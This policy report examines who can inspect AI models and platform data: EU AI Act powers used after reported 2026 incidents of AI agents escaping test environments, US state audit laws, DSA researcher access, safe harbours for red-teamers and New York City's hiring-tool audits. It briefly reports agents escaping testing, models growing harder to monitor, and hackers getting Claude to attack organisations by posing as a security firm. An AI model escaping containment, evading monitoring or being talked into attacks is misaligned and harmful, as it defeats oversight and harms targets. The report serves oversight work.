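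On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained to journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

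By early December the Commission had announced no Article 92 evaluations, orders or fines. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both in December or January. For other providers, the only evidence is the lack of an announcement, so these powers are not known to have been used.

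Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, but the Commission's public statements went further than its record. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because they happened during testing and it exempts some research and development before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment at all. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Act could apply, because the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If a court accepted a broad exemption, the Commission might be able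 to demand the weights of a public model but have no right to see the unreleased model that caused the incidents.

### High-risk systems: rights that nobody can use yet

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale are lawful, will have their own rights of access to high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, a provider must give them full access to its documentation and to its training, validation and test data, as far as they need it for their tasks. To get source code, an authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system conforms to the Act. It must also have exhausted its checks of the data and documents or found them insufficient.

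The authority therefore has to start with the documentation before it can ask for source code. Article 92 sets no such order for general-purpose models, so the Commission can ask for source code at the start if that suits the purpose of the evaluation. As a result, a company that sells a CV-screening tool has more legal protection for its code than the company whose language model the tool runs on.

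Under Annex VII, notified bodies, the private organisations that certify some high-risk systems, also start with the technical documentation, and can have full access to the data sets where they need it. If they are not satisfied with the provider's tests, they run their own. They can enter the premises where the provider designs and tests the system. They can see the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed. A provider that refuses access gets no certificate. But providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, certify their own systems, so no notified body will examine them.

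The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which had been due in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules were postponed because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Until 2 December 2027, an authority can't use the high-risk rules to get a hiring tool's training data.

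The fine for refusing a national authority may also be lower than the fine for refusing the Commission. Article 74 sets no fine for refusal and leaves penalties to the Act's general provisions and national law. Mondaq gives the maximum fine for misleading an authority or a notified body as €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of very capable models to evaluate them and attack them in search of weaknesses, but does not specify that an outsider must do this. Commissioner Virkkunen made the duty sound firmer than it is when she told journalists that the Act obliges these providers to use outside experts for testing. The explicit duty to use outsiders is in the Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

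Signatories to the Code undertake to have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the company has already assessed, a comparison the company initially makes itself. The second is for a company that looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. There are so few evaluators that this could honestly happen. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

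What counts as adequate access depends on the risk and the method of testing. The Code's examples include activations, gradients, token probabilities, the model's chain of thought, fine-tuning, and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant information about training data and earlier test results, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The Code qualifies all of these with "as appropriate" or similar wording, and lets companies limit access for security. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three access levels, which are useful because they turn this flexible standard into a list that a company can be checked against.

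After release, signatories also commit to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to a version with fewer safeguards unless the safety exception applies. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, and not to delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

The Code gives evaluators no right to access if a signatory refuses them. Signatories make their commitment to the AI Office, which can consider a breach when it judges whether a company has complied with Article 55, and can fine the company for breaching that article. The August 2026 requests included a question about how companies had used outside experts, so the AI Office now has at least the companies' own accounts of whether they followed this part of the Code.

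### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois is the only US state that requires developers of the most capable models to undergo an audit. Its law, SB 315, applies to "large frontier developers", which Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes as those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. The law also covers companies based outside Illinois if they develop, deploy or operate a model there. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and whether its internal controls for compliance work.

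Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the law. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the audit is about compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its safety plan without ever asking the model a dangerous question. An auditor who wanted access to the model itself would have to argue that it was "reasonably necessary".

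The state sees less than the auditor. The company publishes a summary and a redacted report, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. An attorney general who suspected that the redactions hid something would probably have to rely on general investigative powers.

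Only the attorney general can enforce the law. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue it is 0.01%, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. If the attorney general treated a refusal to admit the auditor as one violation, the fine would be negligible for a large developer. The embarrassment of a missing or qualified audit report may matter more to the developer than the fine.

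California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to draw up criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It explicitly does not require developers to engage one or undergo an audit. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The designated organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found in any company's models.

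The law does give developers one incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, any audit the company had under a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer that expects lawsuits may therefore want an audit, and an auditor in demand can make access a condition of taking the job. AB 1405, signed at the same time, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither the registry nor a designation gives an auditor a right to see a company's files.

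New York's RAISE Act imposes safety and transparency duties on large developers from 2027 but, according to Skadden, has no audit requirement like Illinois's. It gives outside evaluators no right of access.

### Pledges, bills and British goodwill

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and creates no legal right of access, and the government could not penalize a signatory under it for dismissing its auditor.

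Federal legislation could change this. DLA Piper mentions a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, as one place where legislators are considering independent audits. Neither that draft nor the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, gives anyone a right of access today.

The UK's AI Security Institute has probably tested more leading models than most bodies with statutory powers, and it does so through voluntary agreements with developers. A developer can refuse to share a model, or share it late, without breaking any law. The testing has led developers to fix safety problems before release. The arrangement depends on each developer continuing to find the Institute's help worthwhile, even when a launch is close and the findings are bad.

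### Should access be mandatory?

The incidents of 2026 are a new argument for compulsory access. Virkkunen told reporters that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, even an honest answer to a request for information can be incomplete, and an authority has to examine models and logs to find what is missing. It can do this through voluntary access only if the company agrees when it has the most to lose.

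Supporters also argue that the rest of the law is weak if it relies on self-reporting. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, objects that the most demanding duties in the AI Act rest on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a move from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that it works, and compares the law to audit duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Supporters also argue that voluntary access puts developers who grant it at a competitive disadvantage, because they bear costs and embarrassment that more secretive rivals avoid.

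Opponents of compulsory audits can point to the EU, where the Omnibus exists because legislators set duties before the standards and institutions were ready. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors have had decades to develop such standards for company accounts and only a few years for AI safety. A compulsory audit against vague standards may produce clean reports that reassure people more than they should. Freeman Mathis & Gary describes the audit requirement as contentious among some industry groups.

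A legal minimum can also become the most access that anyone gets. Evaluators who work by invitation sometimes learn things from informal conversations with staff, which a company may stop if its lawyers treat every document as potential evidence. Compelling access also creates diplomatic tension. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. Companies object that compelled access puts weights and trade secrets at risk.

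These objections apply more strongly to a yearly audit of every large developer than to a regulator's power to examine a particular model after something has gone wrong. An annual audit needs agreed standards and enough auditors by a fixed date, while a targeted evaluation needs one competent team and a specific question. The Commission has had the legal basis for targeted evaluations since August. California's approach of establishing auditors before requiring audits looks safer in theory, but it leaves the companies with the most to hide free to avoid audits. Illinois will have its first compulsory audit reports in 2028 or soon after, but its law doesn't guarantee the state an unredacted copy, so even the officials who enforce it may struggle to tell whether the audits were any good.

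## What access do researchers have without a company's invitation?

Academics, journalists and campaigners who act on their own have one substantial right of access in Europe. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires the biggest online platforms and search engines to share data with qualifying researchers. These researchers have no equivalent right to test an AI model. An uninvited tester usually works through an ordinary account, which the company can close.

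Platform data matter to the study of AI because machine-learning systems decide much of what people see online. Recommender systems rank posts by predicting which will hold a user's attention, and advertising systems choose an advert's audience by predicting who will respond. Sending queries to these systems reveals little about them, because their output depends on each user's history. To find out whether a recommender favoured one candidate in an election, researchers need records of what it showed and to whom.

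### When access depended on goodwill

Before the DSA, researchers could get such records only through platforms' voluntary initiatives, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The most ambitious was Social Science One, which Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded in 2018 so that academics could study Facebook's effect on elections without giving the company a veto over their findings. They expected to get the data in about two months, but Facebook took about 20, partly because it had to work out how to protect users' privacy. The main data set, released in February 2020, covered some 38 million web links shared on Facebook, with statistical noise added to hide individuals.

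In September 2021 the New York Times reported that data Facebook had shared with academics left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings the company could not detect. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. Facebook blamed a technical error and apologised. By then academics had been able to use the data for 19 months, and any finding from it about US users as a whole was suspect. They had little to check the data against until Facebook happened to publish the report.

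### How Article 40 works

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about 10% of the population. The European Commission designates these services and enforces the duties. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers have two routes to data.

Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts that any visitor to the service can see. Researchers need a right to it because a study may require millions of posts, too many to collect by hand. They apply directly to the platform, which decides whether to grant access. *Researchers’ access to data*, a guide from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, explains that the data must serve research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or minors. Researchers must also be independent of commercial interests,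 disclose their funding, protect the data and ask for no more than they need.

Article 40(4) covers data that only the company can see. The recitals of the delegated act, the detailed rules that the Commission adopted in July 2025, give examples that include the data behind personalised recommendations, advert targeting, and the results of tests that a platform runs before launching a feature. Because these data are more sensitive, a regulator vets the researcher:

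1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the regulator at home or to the one in the country where the platform is based. For most large platforms that country is Ireland.
2. If the application goes to the home regulator, that regulator gives a preliminary opinion and passes the file on.
3. The regulator in the platform's country decides whether the application meets seven criteria. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists them as the four conditions for public data plus affiliation to a research organisation, a purpose tied to systemic risk, and a promise to publish the results free of charge.
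4. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request", which obliges it to provide the data.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it lacks the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative. Mediation is possible if the two sides can't agree.
6. The platform provides the data, perhaps through an API or in a secure computing environment.

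The regulator can end access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions. According to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, the delegated act also covers documentation, including descriptions of the data's structure and logs of changes. Facebook's earlier partners had to work without a clear data dictionary.

AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* reports that researchers' right to access non-public data should have applied from 17 February 2024. The group, which campaigns on the effects of algorithms, filed a request that day for data on chatbots ahead of the European Parliament elections. The rules took effect 20 months later, long after the vote.

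### X and the 4.7 per cent

For five months after the duty to give researchers access to public data took effect in 2023, X, formerly Twitter, had no process for assessing applications and granted none, according to the Commission's decision of December 2025. Public data were supposed to be easy for researchers to get. The Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for its treatment of researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) analyse the decision in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, using a partly redacted copy that a US congressional committee published.

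In May 2024, X accepted 4.7% of applications. That figure covers only one month, though others have since quoted it as X's general acceptance rate. X named three employees who worked on the applications part-time. It often asked applicants for more information on one point and then rejected them on another. It sometimes took over a month to respond but demanded replies from applicants within two weeks. Successful applicants had strict quotas and roughly the access any customer could buy for $5,000 a month.

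In the decision, the Commission also interprets Article 40(12) to mean that a platform can't charge researchers without offering an alternative, can't require a university post, and can't refuse people for living outside the EU. According to *Digital Services Act* (2026), by the German digital rights outlet netzpolitik.org, the Commission treats a wait of more than two months as an unlawful delay and says eligible researchers may scrape (automatically collect) public pages without the platform's permission. Scraping lets researchers check the data a platform gives them, which Facebook's partners could not easily do.

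Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit organisation, sued X for data access rather than wait for the Commission. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) gives the claimants' account. DRI lost an earlier case, over research on German elections, because it had waited too long to sue. German courts doubt that a matter is urgent if the applicant lets more than a month or two pass. When X refused data for a study of online debate before Hungary's 2026 election, DRI set strict deadlines and sued at once. The regional court in Berlin ruled that it had no jurisdiction, which would have left DRI to sue in Ireland, where X has its EU base and litigation is expensive. On 17 February 2026, Berlin's Higher Regional Court overturned that ruling and ordered X to provide its public data through its API, without quotas, until 30 June.

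The court accepted that researchers hold the right themselves and can enforce it without the Commission. It also rejected X's arguments that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI was an "activist organization with political objectives". But other German courts are free to disagree, and Peers notes that the EU's courts have not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA. The order covered one project for 19 weeks, so the next group that X refuses may have to sue again.

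The Commission's case could change the rules for everyone but has taken much longer. On 15 July 2026 it accepted X's plan to correct the breach. X promised free API access in appropriate volumes, faster screening of applications, and terms of service that allow eligible researchers to scrape. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*, the board of national regulators had judged the proposed changes only partially adequate and the plan as a whole insufficient. X has six months to carry out the plan, and an outside auditor will then check the result, so researchers may wait until 2027 to learn whether a duty from 2023 works. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reports that a tracker of researchers' correspondence with platforms showed no applicant who had received direct access from X. The tracker relies on volunteers, and people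 whom a platform has refused are probably more likely to contribute.

In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. It said that burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. These findings are accusations that the companies can contest. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of Meta's promises binding, but *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, in The Brussels Times, describes only changes to how users report content and appeal against its removal. The Commission also closed two other strands of the case that day. The newspaper's list of continuing strands does not include researcher access, so the Commission may have dropped it.

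### Forty-nine applications for non-public data

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened. Most concerned social media, and the topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The Commission described the applications as under assessment and mentioned no approvals. Regulators aim to decide in about 80 working days, so complete applications filed before late January should have had an answer by 19 May.

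In *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), the Irish law firm Matheson wrote that the Irish regulator had not yet ordered any platform to hand over data and had reportedly rejected one application. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe the rejection of their own application. They and a colleague, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tools did not deliver properly, and for internal material such as content that users had reported.

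The team applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received the Irish regulator's rejection on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of the seven criteria. Among other faults, it did not sufficiently justify the data requested or explain how the team would publish results without exposing personal data. It also failed to prove that the team were university researchers, because the evidence was in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept.

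Two of the team had taken part in a pilot that rehearsed the procedure, so a lack of interest or knowledge doesn't explain the result. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating the application like a bid for research funding. It is a legal procedure, and a university needs to involve its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, including the Irish guidance of February 2026. Later applicants will know better what to submit, but the work of preparing a file may put off small institutions.

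AlgorithmWatch applied in the same week, through the German regulator. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search, and how many stop at AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the links. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the group is already using vetted access for this study. But in its own announcement, AlgorithmWatch reports only the request, and no data are known to have arrived.

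### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. ChatGPT has 159.1 million monthly search users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. From then on, researchers can use Article 40 of the Act to request data about the chatbot.

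Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to study how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, and how this affects news publishers. OpenAI has announced adverts in ChatGPT across Europe, and it must also publish a searchable archive of them that people can use without applying for access.

The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which many conversations don't use. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission has not settled this. The public-data route also fits a chatbot badly, because ChatGPT writes each answer for one user, whereas anyone can collect a public post on X. On the narrowest view, OpenAI might say it has almost no public data to share. A vetted researcher could usefully request records of which sites ChatGPT cited, but Article 40 offers data about a service and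 does not clearly let anyone test the underlying model.

### Testing a model with an ordinary account

To find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to try to make it do so, which the terms of service usually forbid. OpenAI's terms, for example, have barred users from bypassing the safety measures on its products. A company can respond by closing the researcher's account, and the researcher can then no longer repeat the test or check whether the company has fixed the fault.

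In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce close copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results, and banned him again when he opened a new account and reported more. It then added a warning to its terms that attempts to infringe copyright could lead to legal action. Southen published his findings anyway, with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

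Legal threats can deter people from testing AI systems even when they only type prompts. In February 2024 OpenAI told a US court that the New York Times, which was suing it over copyright, had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products. The newspaper had prompted ChatGPT until it reproduced articles. A doctoral student without the newspaper's lawyers might decide not to run such a test.

Researchers who test AI models without a company's permission face legal uncertainty in the US. Researchers asked for an exemption from the federal ban on circumventing digital locks on copyrighted works so that they could test AI models for bias and similar faults. The Librarian of Congress refused in October 2024, on the Copyright Office's advice. The Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms of service and control of accounts, which an exemption would not change.

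It is unclear how often companies ban or threaten researchers, because the evidence is mainly individual cases and researchers' stated fears. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) still list both risks in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, but the work they cite is from 2024. In their own study of twelve African projects that evaluated AI, teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power or model access were at most partially independent. A team that runs its tests on free credits from a developer has reason to worry about annoying that developer, even if nobody has threatened it.

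Uninvited testing doesn't follow the five stages in order. Researchers have an account but no permission to test, so they use the system and report on it without a grant, and the company may cut off their access afterwards. Researchers who seek platform data, by contrast, have a right to it but seldom receive it.

| Case | Furthest stage known | Where it broke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social Science One | Reported | Delivery: late, and without about half of US users |
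| Public data from X, 2023–24 | Requested in nearly all cases | Delivery: X refused or stalled |
| DRI's study of the Hungarian election | Requested, with delivery ordered by a court | Delivery: X refused until the court stepped in |
| Public data from Meta and TikTok | Delivered | Delivery: partial or unreliable data, on preliminary findings |
| The Dutch team's TikTok study | Requested | Between request and delivery: the regulator refused before TikTok had to answer |
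| AlgorithmWatch on AI Overviews | Requested | No outcome known |
| ChatGPT search data | Granted from January 2027 | Nothing to deliver yet |
| Southen's tests of Midjourney | Reported | No grant: bans followed his reports |

### What a safe harbour would change

A safe harbour is a promise that a company won't sue or ban people who test its system in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask AI companies for a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they follow the company's rules for reporting vulnerabilities, and a technical one, which would protect them from losing their accounts. Since a company can't easily recognise a researcher from prompts alone, the paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that the company could offer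 a transparent appeal after a suspension.

The paper argues that companies' own researcher access programmes are no substitute for this protection, because the companies choose who takes part. Several of its authors test AI systems themselves and would benefit from the protection. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

Some companies already had safe harbours for conventional security research, such as finding a flaw that exposes customers' data, but these did not clearly cover attempts to get harmful answers from a model. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, after reading a draft of their paper, extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though they found the scope still ambiguous. A legal safe harbour protects researchers from lawsuits but does not necessarily stop the company from banning their accounts.

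By 2026 the broadest promise not to retaliate against evaluators was in the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. It covers both legal and technical retaliation, but evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse users' data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The promise accompanies the free access given to evaluators the company has accepted, so it may not protect an uninvited researcher with an ordinary paid account, who needs it most. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a model safe harbour for AI research that any developer can adopt. Researchers still have to read each company's policy before starting.

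Testers who are protected still need someone to tell when they find a flaw. Freedom to Tinker, a blog from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a workshop in October 2024 at which Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared AI with software security. People who break into software for a living follow established rules about whom to tell and when. Carlini said that when he found flaws in AI, he simply wrote a paper and put it online. When hundreds of other companies have built a flawed model into their products, it isn't clear whether he should tell the developer, those companies or all of them.

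*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI systems. Researchers would file standard reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and include a legal safe harbour. A shared body would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, since a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. At the Princeton workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a similar scheme with a process for settling disputes. Software companies have less need of such a process because they can usually agree that a stolen password is a fault. Whether a chatbot's answer is biased is often a matter of opinion, and a developer that decides alone may reject reports it finds embarrassing.

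### When misuse poses as research

Companies are cautious mainly because someone planning a poisoning and a safety tester may send the same prompt. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The hackers had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was running defensive tests. If companies kept accounts open for anyone who claimed to be doing research, such groups would make that claim too.

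False claims to be a researcher could outnumber true ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts for dangerous requests, and 100 belong to real researchers. If only 5% of the other 9,900 falsely claim to be researchers, the company receives 495 false claims and 100 true ones, so 83% of the claims are false. If an outside body checks the claims and catches 95% of the false ones, about 25 false claims remain beside the 100 true ones, and the false share falls to 20%. That may still be too high if the accounts ask about biological weapons.

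This reasoning supports checks on people who test for the most dangerous abilities. It is a much weaker justification for a ban like Midjourney's, since an artist who generates film stills to show that a machine copies them endangers nobody. Tests for bias, privacy leaks or copied text rarely produce anything a criminal could use, and a company could, without vetting anyone, promise not to punish the people who run them.

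Article 40 similarly sets light conditions for access to public data and requires full vetting for the rest. X made even the light conditions an obstacle while it judged the applications itself, and the regulators' vetting has so far led to a documented refusal and no known delivery of data.

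## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring software?

New York City has required independent bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. It was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial automated systems, and researchers and state officials have since studied how the requirement worked. Illinois won't have reports under its audit law for AI developers until 2028, so the city's record is the best evidence so far of what compulsory audits achieve.

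Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the year before the employer uses it. The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and what characteristics the tool assesses. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1,500 per violation per day.

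The law requires an audit only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Suppose two employers buy the same CV-scoring program. One gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, and the other does the reverse. The first needs an audit and the second doesn't, but only the employers know what weights they use.

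### How an auditor calculates the impact ratio

The audit compares how often a tool favours each group of candidates. The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool moves to the next stage. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

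In a hypothetical example, a tool screens 400 men and 300 women over two years. It advances 120 of the men (30%) and 66 of the women (22%), so the impact ratio for women is:

22% / 30% = 0.73

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection process may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it may be breaking others.

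The result also depends on which records the auditor counts. The table splits the same candidates by year.

| Period | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 60 of 200 (30%) | 27 of 150 (18%) | 0.60 |
| Second year | 60 of 200 (30%) | 39 of 150 (26%) | 0.87 |
| Both years | 120 of 400 (30%) | 66 of 300 (22%) | 0.73 |

An auditor who used only the second year would report a ratio well above 0.8. Cen and Alur note that the law lets auditors leave out periods of data as long as they disclose the choice. In *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), one auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

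The auditor can do this audit with only a list of candidates that gives each person's sex, race or ethnicity, and score or decision from the tool. The auditor doesn't need the weights, the training data, or the ability to query the tool.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

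| Employers | Number | Audit reports found | Notices found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With New York City jobs listed | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without such jobs listed | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit report and a notice. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent privately to applicants.

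The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the city's restaurants or warehouses. It also included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot, which probably raised the share of employers with a report. The search took place less than five months after enforcement began, and some employers may have published reports later.

An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They list seven possible explanations for a missing report, which have different legal consequences. They therefore do not read these figures as a 95% rate of law-breaking.

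| Why an outsider finds nothing | Is it a breach? |
| --- | --- |
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the tool is in scope |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but won't publish it | Yes, if it is using the tool |
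| It sends the notice by email or post | No |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may well have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check. If 20 of the 267 employers with New York jobs used tools within the law's scope, the 14 audit reports would mean that 70% of those employers had published one. If 200 did, the share would be 7%.

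Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. But auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They asked why and got no reply, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

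Employers have a reason to hide poor results, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone sue them for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and argue that a lawsuit could cost much more. But the settlement they cite, in an age discrimination case, was for $365,000, so a lawsuit would not necessarily cost more than the maximum fine. Employers will also consider the chance of being caught, though, and the city was catching almost nobody.

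The city's rules allow an auditor to leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because ratios based on few people are unreliable. Employers left out 20% of the impact ratios under this rule, mostly those for indigenous groups.

### What auditors could not get

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Some of the researchers had campaigned for stronger rules when they commented on the city's draft. Not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part.

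The interviewees' main difficulty was that the law places its duties on the employer, while the vendor that makes the software often holds the data. The city limited the law to employers because most vendors are based elsewhere, so auditors had to persuade vendors that had no duty to help. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive data, and two interviewees said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers kept auditors from the data they needed. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data. Others received limited data through an API or a controlled database.

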